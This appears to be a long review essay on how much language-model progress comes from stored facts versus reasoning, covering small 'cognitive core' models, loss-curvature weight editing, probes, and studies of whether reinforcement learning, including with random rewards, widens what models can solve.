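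The table still doesn't show that all the other gains came from reasoning. A model can store different facts in the same amount of space. Olmo 3 beat its predecessor on GPQA but did worse on PopQA, which would look like better reasoning even if the model had only replaced trivia with chemistry. Li's questions cover too narrow a range of knowledge to detect this, and 43% of those in the three hardest tiers ask about individual computer scientists. Contamination could also explain some of the gains.

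The leading models have continued to gain factual knowledge. Larger models store more facts, as Zhou and colleagues also found with their knowledge scales, and developers have kept building larger ones. Li's example is Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from 2023. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the sample at 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% without thinking and 46% with thinking.

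DeepSeek's jump shows that even these questions don't measure storage alone. Thinking can help a model recall what it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found. Across 30 pairs of models, though, turning thinking on added only 2.3 points on average, and it didn't help on tier 7. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer, mostly scored about 1 point higher than the ordinary versions.

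The share of progress that comes from stored facts therefore depends on the models being compared. It is probably small between two models of equal size released a year apart, at least for obscure facts, but it could be substantial between a model and a successor ten times larger.

### Parameters or data

A developer with a fixed amount of computation for training has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could train a model with 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, or one with 250 million parameters on 4 billion tokens.

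In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model size at nine compute budgets, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The best model for knowledge questions was larger than the best one for predicting text in general. The best model for code was smaller, which left more of the budget for data. The difference was clearest at low budgets.

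Knowledge needed more parameters than code even when the two had equal shares of the training data. The original mixture contained about three times as many knowledge-rich documents as documents with code, which could have explained the difference. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mixture at the smallest compute budget, taking knowledge from 22% to 85% of the data and code from 11% to 84%. The best model size for code increased with the share of code, and the same happened with knowledge, though less clearly. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

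If that is right, it would help explain the results above. When developers train a model on more text without making it larger, the model can keep improving at tasks like coding after it has little room left for new facts.

Roberts and colleagues treat code as a proxy for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. The proxy is imperfect because programmers also have to remember function names and standard algorithms, and much of that is procedural knowledge. The study also measured how much probability a model gave to a reference answer, not whether the model could work out a program that runs. The knowledge tests are mixed too. One of them, SQuAD, supplies a passage that contains the answer, so it mostly tests reading. The study therefore compares benchmarks that lean toward knowledge with benchmarks that lean toward reasoning, and the true difference between the two abilities could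 be larger or smaller than the one it found.

### A model without the facts

If reasoning fits into fewer and fewer parameters while facts don't, a developer might try to keep the reasoning and leave out most of the facts. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, calls the result a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* defines it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

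In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy argued that pretraining does two unrelated things: it gives a model knowledge, and it develops general methods for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it when they should be working something out, and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* quotes a prediction from the podcast that in 20 years, a model with a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation and look up any facts it lacked.

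There are practical reasons to want such a model. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke points out that a phone can't run a very large model, and that it seems wasteful to compute with weights that store the names of the kings of England when the task is to find an important email. A search could supply the occasional fact with much less computation. Small models have also improved a lot. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored around 44% on MMLU, and a Gemma model 58 times smaller now scores around 65%.

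But Goedecke doubts that the most useful models will ever be strong reasoners with almost no general knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and apply it more widely only after a lot of practice. The examples may be "load-bearing", meaning that a model that lost them would also lose the technique. For instance, a model might learn what a controlled experiment is from hundreds of real ones, and it isn't obvious that it could forget them all and still design a good one.

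Goedecke also worries that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, which may need many parameters. Research at Anthropic found that a question about dogs activated a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a larger model also had recognizable patterns for "animal" and "pet". Unlike the objection about examples, this one would apply even if a developer could remove every fact without harm, because the remaining reasoning might not fit into a billion parameters.

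The densing law is some evidence against the second objection, since small models keep reaching scores that once required large ones. It doesn't settle the first objection, because those small models were trained on enormous amounts of factual text. Even if they store few obscure facts, they still store many common ones, and reasoning may depend on those.

*OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models built on Karpathy's principle, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The models trained on more than 3 million questions paired with Wikipedia passages. They had to answer from the passages alone, or reply that the passages didn't contain enough information. In one example, the passage claims that Charles de Gaulle became the first US president in 2022. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered "Charles de Gaulle", as the task required, while a Llama model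 with 8 billion parameters answered "George Washington" from its stored knowledge.

The small models matched or beat general-purpose models two to six times their size on tests of this kind. The smaller one scored 9.5 points higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on passages that contradict real-world facts. This shows that specialized training can make a small model much better at using the text it is given. But the comparison favours the small models, since the larger ones had no such training, and most of the training questions required finding a single fact in a paragraph.

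It also isn't a test of reasoning without knowledge. Savkin and colleagues started from Qwen3 base models, which had already had ordinary pretraining, and trained them not to use their stored knowledge. They list "implicit world knowledge" among the things a model needs to connect one passage with another. They also trained the small models to imitate chains of thought generated by a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters. The tiny ARC solvers described earlier come closer to reasoning without facts, but they can only solve puzzles.

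*Evolve* (2026) describes a system that keeps its facts in a separate store and uses a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for language and reasoning. In one mode, the model is instructed to suppress its own knowledge and support every claim with a retrieved passage. Karpathy expects a cognitive core to recognize when it doesn't know something, but *Evolve* reports that small models are unreliable judges of what they know. The system therefore retrieves passages for every factual question, even when the model already has the answer.

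## Looking for knowledge and reasoning inside the weights

Karpathy's cognitive core is possible only if developers can take out most of a model's facts and leave its reasoning intact. A direct test is to remove some of a trained model's weights and see which abilities get worse. Researchers at Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, ran this test in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

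They mainly used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Its training data is public, so they could search it for passages the model had memorized. They gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as memorized if the model predicted the next 48 tokens exactly.

### Sharp and flat directions

The method relies on loss curvature. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. If a model had only two weights, we could draw the loss as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley, and the curvature in a direction measures how sharply the ground rises as we step that way. A step of length d in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about hd²/2. In a real model, a direction is a combination of changes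 to many weights.

Earlier researchers measured curvature for one training example at a time. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, proposed it as a sign that a model had memorized that example. A small change to the relevant weights can ruin exact recall and sharply increase the loss.

Averaging over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999. The average curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. Another direction might help with grammar and have a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is also 1. After averaging, each memorized direction looks ten times flatter than the shared one, although it is 100 times sharper for its own passage.

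### Cutting out the flat components

Most of a language model's weights form large grids, or matrices, that each turn one list of numbers into another. Calculating the exact curvature would require an entry for every pair of weights, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the numbers entering each matrix and the gradients at its output, which measure how much the loss would change if the output changed. From each of these two records they extracted a set of patterns (eigenvectors), each with a strength (an eigenvalue).

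Pairing one output pattern with one input pattern gives one component of the matrix. Its curvature mass is

Π_ij = λ_i × μ_j

where λ_i is the strength of output pattern i and μ_j is the strength of input pattern j. A component therefore has a high mass if its input is common in the text and its output matters for prediction. The edit keeps the components with the highest mass until they add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

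For example, if the output patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and the input patterns have strengths 4 and 1, the four masses are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With a threshold of 60%, the edit keeps only the component with mass 12, which is 60% of the total, and deletes the other three.

The researchers used that 60% threshold in three of the model's 32 layers, which process text one after another. In those three layers, they edited only the MLP, which works on one token at a time, and left the attention part, which moves information between tokens, unchanged. They chose the layers and the threshold by testing the edit on passages they knew the model had memorized.

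### What the model lost

The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Test | Main requirement | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages | Exact recitation | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Memorized historical quotations | Exact recitation | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| TriviaQA | Stored facts | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | Reading | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
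| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 tasks, mostly reasoning | 49.9 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Boolean expressions (one of the 27) | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

On the tests the researchers highlight, the model kept 95–106% of its score on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that come with a source, 74–86% on facts from memory and 66–74% on mathematics.

The two versions of TriviaQA are the most useful comparison. The model lost 13 points when it had to remember the answer but only 4 when it could read it, so the edit damaged recall more than the ability to understand the question. (Oddly, the unedited model did slightly worse with the page than without it, so the two versions may differ in other ways too.)

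The evidence for better logic is weak. The gain on Boolean expressions amounts to about 12 questions out of 250, and the paper's own example of an improvement contains faulty reasoning. Given "False or not (True) and False", the edited model groups the terms in the wrong order and wrongly decides that "False or not (True)" is true, but still reaches the correct answer, "False". It seems safer to conclude that the edit preserved logical reasoning than that it improved it.

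The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts each token) from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler technique can also find the weights involved in recitation. It ignores the text and drops the smallest components of a matrix, and it reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, almost the same as the curvature edit.

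An experiment with an image classifier gives clearer evidence that the edit targets memorization. In the training data, 10% of the images had random labels, which the classifier could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave the false label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It also became more accurate on new images.

In the language model, the edit mostly removed rare facts. Recall of very common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while recall of the rarest kind, the names of company CEOs, fell by 78%. The edited model could still answer most of the trivia questions. The experiment shows that a model can lose many obscure facts and still do logic, but it doesn't show that reasoning would survive without the common facts that Goedecke suspects it depends on.

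### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall, even though logic survived. Accuracy on multistep arithmetic problems fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same chain of thought as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but it added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

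The MMLU-Pro results by subject also suggest that calculation was affected most. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while history fell only from 34.7% to 33.1% and computer science stayed the same. Business had the second-largest drop, perhaps because many of its questions involve arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorized the answers to many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it doesn't need for most text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, compares the model's arithmetic to people's use of memorized multiplication tables.

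The model has room for a table of sums. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and each answer takes at most 7.6 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the whole table would fit into about 38,000 parameters.

However, research on similar models suggests that they calculate. According to IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers as spirals (helices) and add by combining them. They confirmed this by altering the models' internal activity. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents numbers as positions on circles.

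The circles work like dials. A dial with 10 positions tracks a number's last digit, and one with 100 positions tracks its last two. To add 47 and 38, the model can turn the first dial 8 places from 7, landing on 5, and the second 38 places from 47, landing on 85. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a researcher's web page that reproduces part of Goodfire's work, reports six such dials at layer 18, with between 2 and 100 positions. The same dials appear when the model works out which day comes six days after Sunday. A memorized table of sums wouldn't help with weekdays, so the dials look much more like a method than memorization.

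A stored method for adding is procedural knowledge, which suggests a different interpretation of the edit. A component with low curvature matters little for most text. That is true of components that store memorized passages, but also of those that store rare facts or a method for adding that the model needs only for sums. The edit may therefore separate widely used weights from narrowly used ones, and separate knowledge from reasoning only indirectly.

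This remains uncertain for OLMo 2. The research on dials and helices used other models, and nobody has reported whether the curvature edit breaks such a mechanism. Merullo and colleagues also cite a study that found language models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb, so OLMo 2 might use both.

If curvature reflects how widely the text uses a component, it should depend on the text. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar dependence on the data in small image classifiers. They trained a classifier with wrong labels on 10% of the images, then calculated the curvature exactly rather than approximating it. In one late layer, memorized and properly learned images separated well when the calculation used only correctly labelled images, but much less well when it included the wrong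 labels.

By the same logic, measuring OLMo 2's curvature on text full of sums should give a higher curvature for whatever the model uses for arithmetic, and the edit might then leave that part intact. This experiment would take fairly little compute and would help show whether the model's arithmetic got worse because of how it does arithmetic or because of which text the researchers sampled.

### Reading answers from the layers

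Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and examines the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. Wang and colleagues tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks, classing 8 as mainly knowledge and 16 as mainly reasoning. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters more closely, using two benchmarks of each kind.

At each layer, they recorded the model's internal state after it had read a multiple-choice question but before it began to answer. They then trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from that state, and tested it on questions not used in training. If the probe scores higher than always guessing the most common option would, the state contains information about the answer.

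The probes became more accurate through the middle and later layers on the knowledge benchmarks, SciQ (school science) and BioMixQA (biomedicine). On the reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA, their accuracy stayed near chance in Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 but rose from about layer 20 in Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | Type | Qwen2.5 probe's best gain over guessing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
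| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

In Qwen2.5, BioMixQA is much closer to LogiQA than to SciQ. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning therefore depends heavily on SciQ, which is also an easy test for these models. A fairer comparison would use benchmarks of similar difficulty.

A probe can show that a simple classifier can read information from a model's state, but not that the model uses that information. A model might represent the right option clearly at layer 20 and still choose another. The only way to find out whether the representation affects the answer is to change it and see if the answer changes. Wang and colleagues did no such experiments, and they describe their results as associations.

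A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing either, since the model may hold it in a more complicated form. In this case, though, the model apparently hadn't worked out many of the answers before it started writing, so there may have been little for the probes to find. Qwen2.5 answered 39% of the MathQA questions correctly with ordinary prompting and 83% when told to reason step by step. The probes may therefore have detected the difference between answers a model can recall at once and answers it still has to derive, which is close to how Wang and colleagues define knowledge and reasoning. That would be evidence about when a model reasons more than about where in the model the reasoning happens.

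Their other internal measurements are harder to interpret. In the lowest layers, the share of near-zero values varied a lot across benchmarks, but it didn't differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Much of the variation came from how the questions ended. When the researchers added the word "Answer:" to every question, the ranking of the benchmarks changed considerably.

The difference is clearer in the scores themselves. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the average reasoning score of 14 of the 16 models, but raised the average knowledge score of only 9, about as many as chance would produce. Within a model family, larger size also improved knowledge more reliably than reasoning. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found by rating the questions.

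### Disabling one ability at a time

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled weights, as Merullo and colleagues did, but chose which ones to disable by ability. They listed ten abilities, including long-term knowledge, deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers who saw a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92% of the time.

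For each ability, the researchers estimated how much every weight mattered by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on those questions. They set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and tested the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The ability impact score is

AIS = (P − P_a) / (P − P_chance)

where P is the original accuracy, P_a is the accuracy with ability a disabled, and P_chance is the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model falls from 75% to 70% on a four-option test, the score is 5/50 = 0.10.

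In the curvature experiment, OLMo 2 kept 68% of its score on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, but that figure includes marks it could have earned by guessing. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would earn about 10%, and the model lost more than half of its score above that level.

The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. NQ-Open is a test of factual questions with no source supplied, and HumanEval is a programming test.

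| Disabled ability | GSM8K | LogiQA | NQ-Open | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.086 | 0.266 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.070 | 0.227 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.130 |

On GSM8K, disabling long-term knowledge hurt performance more than disabling any other ability, and quantitative reasoning tied for only sixth among the ten abilities. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks test a mixture of abilities and that labels such as "math" or "logic" describe them poorly. The negative scores on LogiQA mean that the model did slightly better without the weights for long-term knowledge, perhaps because outside facts are a distraction when the puzzle includes everything needed to solve it.

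But the method seems to fail a basic check. NQ-Open tests stored facts, so zeroing the weights selected for long-term knowledge should lower its scores the most. Zeroing the weights selected for spatial reasoning lowered them more, though few trivia questions need spatial reasoning. The weights selected for an ability are probably used for many other things too. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the named ability.

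The published figures are also inconsistent. Disabling the weights for contextual recall (remembering details from a passage) lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an impact score of 0.33 for this drop, but the paper reports 0.088. The exact values are therefore unreliable, although the claim that most benchmarks need several abilities is still plausible.

In one of the paper's examples, Charisma walks for 5 minutes of every hour at work and works 8 hours a day, and the model has to calculate how long she walks in 5 days. The correct answer is 200 minutes, but a damaged model converted the 8 hours into 480 minutes, multiplied by 5 minutes and then by 5 days, and answered 12,000. Its arithmetic was correct but its reasoning was wrong, whereas OLMo 2, after the curvature edit, reasoned correctly about the sheep problem but made an addition error. Two examples prove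 little, but they suggest that damage to a model's weights can impair its ability to set up a problem without impairing its arithmetic, or the reverse.

### Facts below, reasoning above

A common view is that a model's lower layers store facts and its upper layers reason with them. Wang and colleagues summarize the evidence for it. Researchers found in 2021 that the MLPs in lower and middle layers store factual associations, and others later changed particular stored facts by editing middle layers. In further experiments, researchers found that upper layers are important for arithmetic and multi-step problems. Yang and colleagues compared fast and slow answers from the same models and also reported some division of labour between layers.

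The newer results only partly fit this view. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation best by editing layers 23 to 25 of 32. The edit also damaged factual recall and left logic mostly intact, the opposite of what one would expect if upper layers only reasoned. The addition module in Llama 3.1 is at layer 18, near the middle. Using probes, Wang and colleagues found factual answers in the middle and later layers, but this is compatible with the view, since a model could retrieve a fact in a lower layer and pass it upwards.

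These experiments measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Reciting a long passage is different from recalling that Paris is the capital of France, and a layer that matters for producing an answer may not be where the model stores it. Where memorization happens also seems to vary with the type of network. Bernstein and colleagues could separate memorized images from the rest in the first layer of the image classifiers they studied, but not in the last. In small transformers, the design that language models use, they could do so in an MLP but not in the attention part of the same layer.

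Other research suggests that knowledge and reasoning can share a layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a finding by Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activity distinguishes questions that need reasoning from those that need recall. The curvature edit likewise separates components within one matrix. The claim about layers therefore seems reasonable as a rough tendency, but it doesn't mean a developer could remove a model's facts by deleting its lower half.

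### Small models with public weights

The experiments that looked inside language models all used small models. Merullo and colleagues edited models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the probes and *Benchmark Profiling* both used models with 7 or 8 billion. The leading developers keep their weights private, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the models that set records.

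The results could change with model size, especially for arithmetic. The OLMo 2 model solved only two-thirds of GSM8K problems before the edit, and a model that calculates reliably may use mechanisms that the edit would damage less. Goodfire says it is an open question where advanced mathematics would fall between memorization and reasoning in more capable models.

The experiments also examined individual models, not the change from one generation to the next. Researchers could study that change by applying the same edit to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The edit should remove much of Olmo 3's lead over OLMo 2 on GPQA if that lead depends on narrowly used facts, but most of the lead should survive if it comes from better general reasoning.

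## Training a model to reason without teaching it new facts

Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing OLMo 2 with Olmo 3, which differ in both pretraining and post-training. The model has the same size and pretraining before and after, and the extra training uses problems with checkable answers, which supply very little new information.

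### How the training works

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on competition mathematics. Each round of a common method, GRPO, has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes eight answers, each with a chain of thought.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
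3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / sd, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

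The model is given no worked solutions. It learns only from text it generated itself, and each reward carries at most one bit of information. The longest run Yue and colleagues report had 450 rounds of 128 problems, with 8 rewards per problem, so the rewards carried at most 450 × 128 × 8 = 460,800 bits. That is enough to store the personal details of about 9,700 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, while a model of this size could store the details of about 294 million. Any large gain must therefore come mostly from better use of what the model already had.

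### One attempt or many

Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether the trained model could solve problems that were beyond the base model, or only solved the same problems more often. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 50% but lowers it on B to zero.

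| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@1 | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Trained model, pass@1 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Base model, pass@256 | 99.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Trained model, pass@256 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on one attempt and much worse on 256. (In practice, researchers don't know p. They collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k attempts.)

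Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models scored higher when k was small, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate these numbers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed easily guessed problems and read the chains of thought for the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. This sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

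The effect of longer training is visible in their results for Qwen2.5-7B, given here in percent.

| Rounds of training | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 rounds, the model improved about equally on the training problems and on new ones. After that, it gained 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so it was probably learning the specific problems it trained on. Even training meant to improve reasoning can lead to memorization if it goes on long enough.

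The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen that range. Three of the six reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared finished very slightly above the base model at pass@256 on new problems. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k, as expected, because a teacher's worked solutions carry far more information than a reward of 0 or 1.

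In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that changing a small share of a model's tokens could reproduce most of the gain from training. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers then had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. But small changes can redirect a whole solution, and the answers with substitutions were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. Choosing what to do next is also a large part of reasoning, so a gain that depends on a few choices could still be a real gain in reasoning.

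### Problems the base model never solves

In standard training, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will succeed in a group of eight attempts less than 0.1% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems just beyond its ability. Training for longer or starting with easier problems might get around this.

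Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), this happened mostly where the starting model was weak. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested such claims on problems that the starting models had failed 1,024 times in a row. Models trained by reinforcement learning, including one with prolonged training, solved only a modest share of them.

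*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the most detailed check so far, compared 20 publicly released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the versions they started from. It divided each gain into three parts. "Finishing" means reaching an answer before the token limit, "reliability" means being right more often once finished, and "reach" means solving problems that the other version finished eight times and got wrong every time. Reach is one version's wins minus the other's, because chance alone will give each version a few.

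On physics problems, with each model at the token limit it was trained under, reliability contributed an average of 2.6 points, finishing 1.7 and reach 0.3. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained version had solved, and only 3.5% of them remained in that group after further sampling and a reading of the solutions.

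When training helps a model finish its answers within a token limit, the higher scores can look like better reasoning. On the problems where training helped most at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%, so they could already solve most of these problems but had been running out of tokens.

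These results don't entirely refute ProRL. Yang's definition of reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens. If those count as unsolved, the reach of ProRL's second version rises to 6.7 points. All 20 models also started from versions that already wrote long chains of thought, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, but when applied after training on example solutions, it mainly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. However, 32 attempts are too few to rule out the base model catching up with more attempts.

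On other tasks, reinforcement learning has more clearly expanded the range of problems a model can solve. AuXSpec is a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for computer programs. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 96.3% of its test problems, up from 85.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved.

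Yue and colleagues had suggested that training on tasks with many steps and feedback from an environment might get past the limit they found, and there is now some evidence for this. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models trained on such tasks kept their lead as the number of attempts grew. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model than those Yue and colleagues studied, to search for information. It did better in two attempts after training than in 16 before, though 16 is again a small number. The largest commercial models remain mostly untested in this way. *Magistral* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a commercial model's AIME 2024 accuracy by nearly 50%, but a pass@1 gain doesn't show whether the model could solve anything new.

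Small experiments suggest a reason for the mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a model trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to use the pattern A/B + C even though its training included no problems of that form, apparently by reusing parts of other patterns. The base model could write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the right puzzles. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to control what a model knew, and found that reinforcement learning built new combinations of skills only if the model had already learned the separate skills.

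*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that there may be no single answer to whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because it depends on which component skills the base model has. This seems right, and it fits both sides' results. Reinforcement learning will mostly make a model more reliable if it already combines its skills occasionally, but a model that has the skills and almost never combines them can learn something new, if it succeeds often enough during training to be rewarded for it. In both cases, the component skills come from earlier training, and many of them are procedural knowledge.

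### Rewards at random

Training can raise a model's score even when rewards are assigned at random instead of by a checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or sometimes harmed them, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model.

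In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had memorized the MATH-500 test, so they gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without being shown the full questions. In one example, a related Qwen model received only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", correctly supplied the rest (whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power), and gave the correct answer, 7.

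Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen, neither model completed any. This is strong evidence of contamination.

Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The researchers also found that Qwen's base model did much worse when questions were put in a standard chat format, so some of the apparent gain from training was just the model regaining that lost performance.

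Contamination doesn't explain every such result. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated school mathematics problems and found that random rewards could help OLMo 2 too, if training began late enough in the model's development. One version rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of its 16 runs, but the average gain across them was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires a test of correctness, which the random rewards were supposed to exclude.

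In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best run, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions, so training had presumably made it more inclined to use a method it already had.

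Researchers still disagree about how random rewards strengthen useful habits instead of useless ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to a rule that limits the size of each update, which may change how varied the model's answers are. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something already in the weights, whether memorized answers, a method or a habit of formatting.

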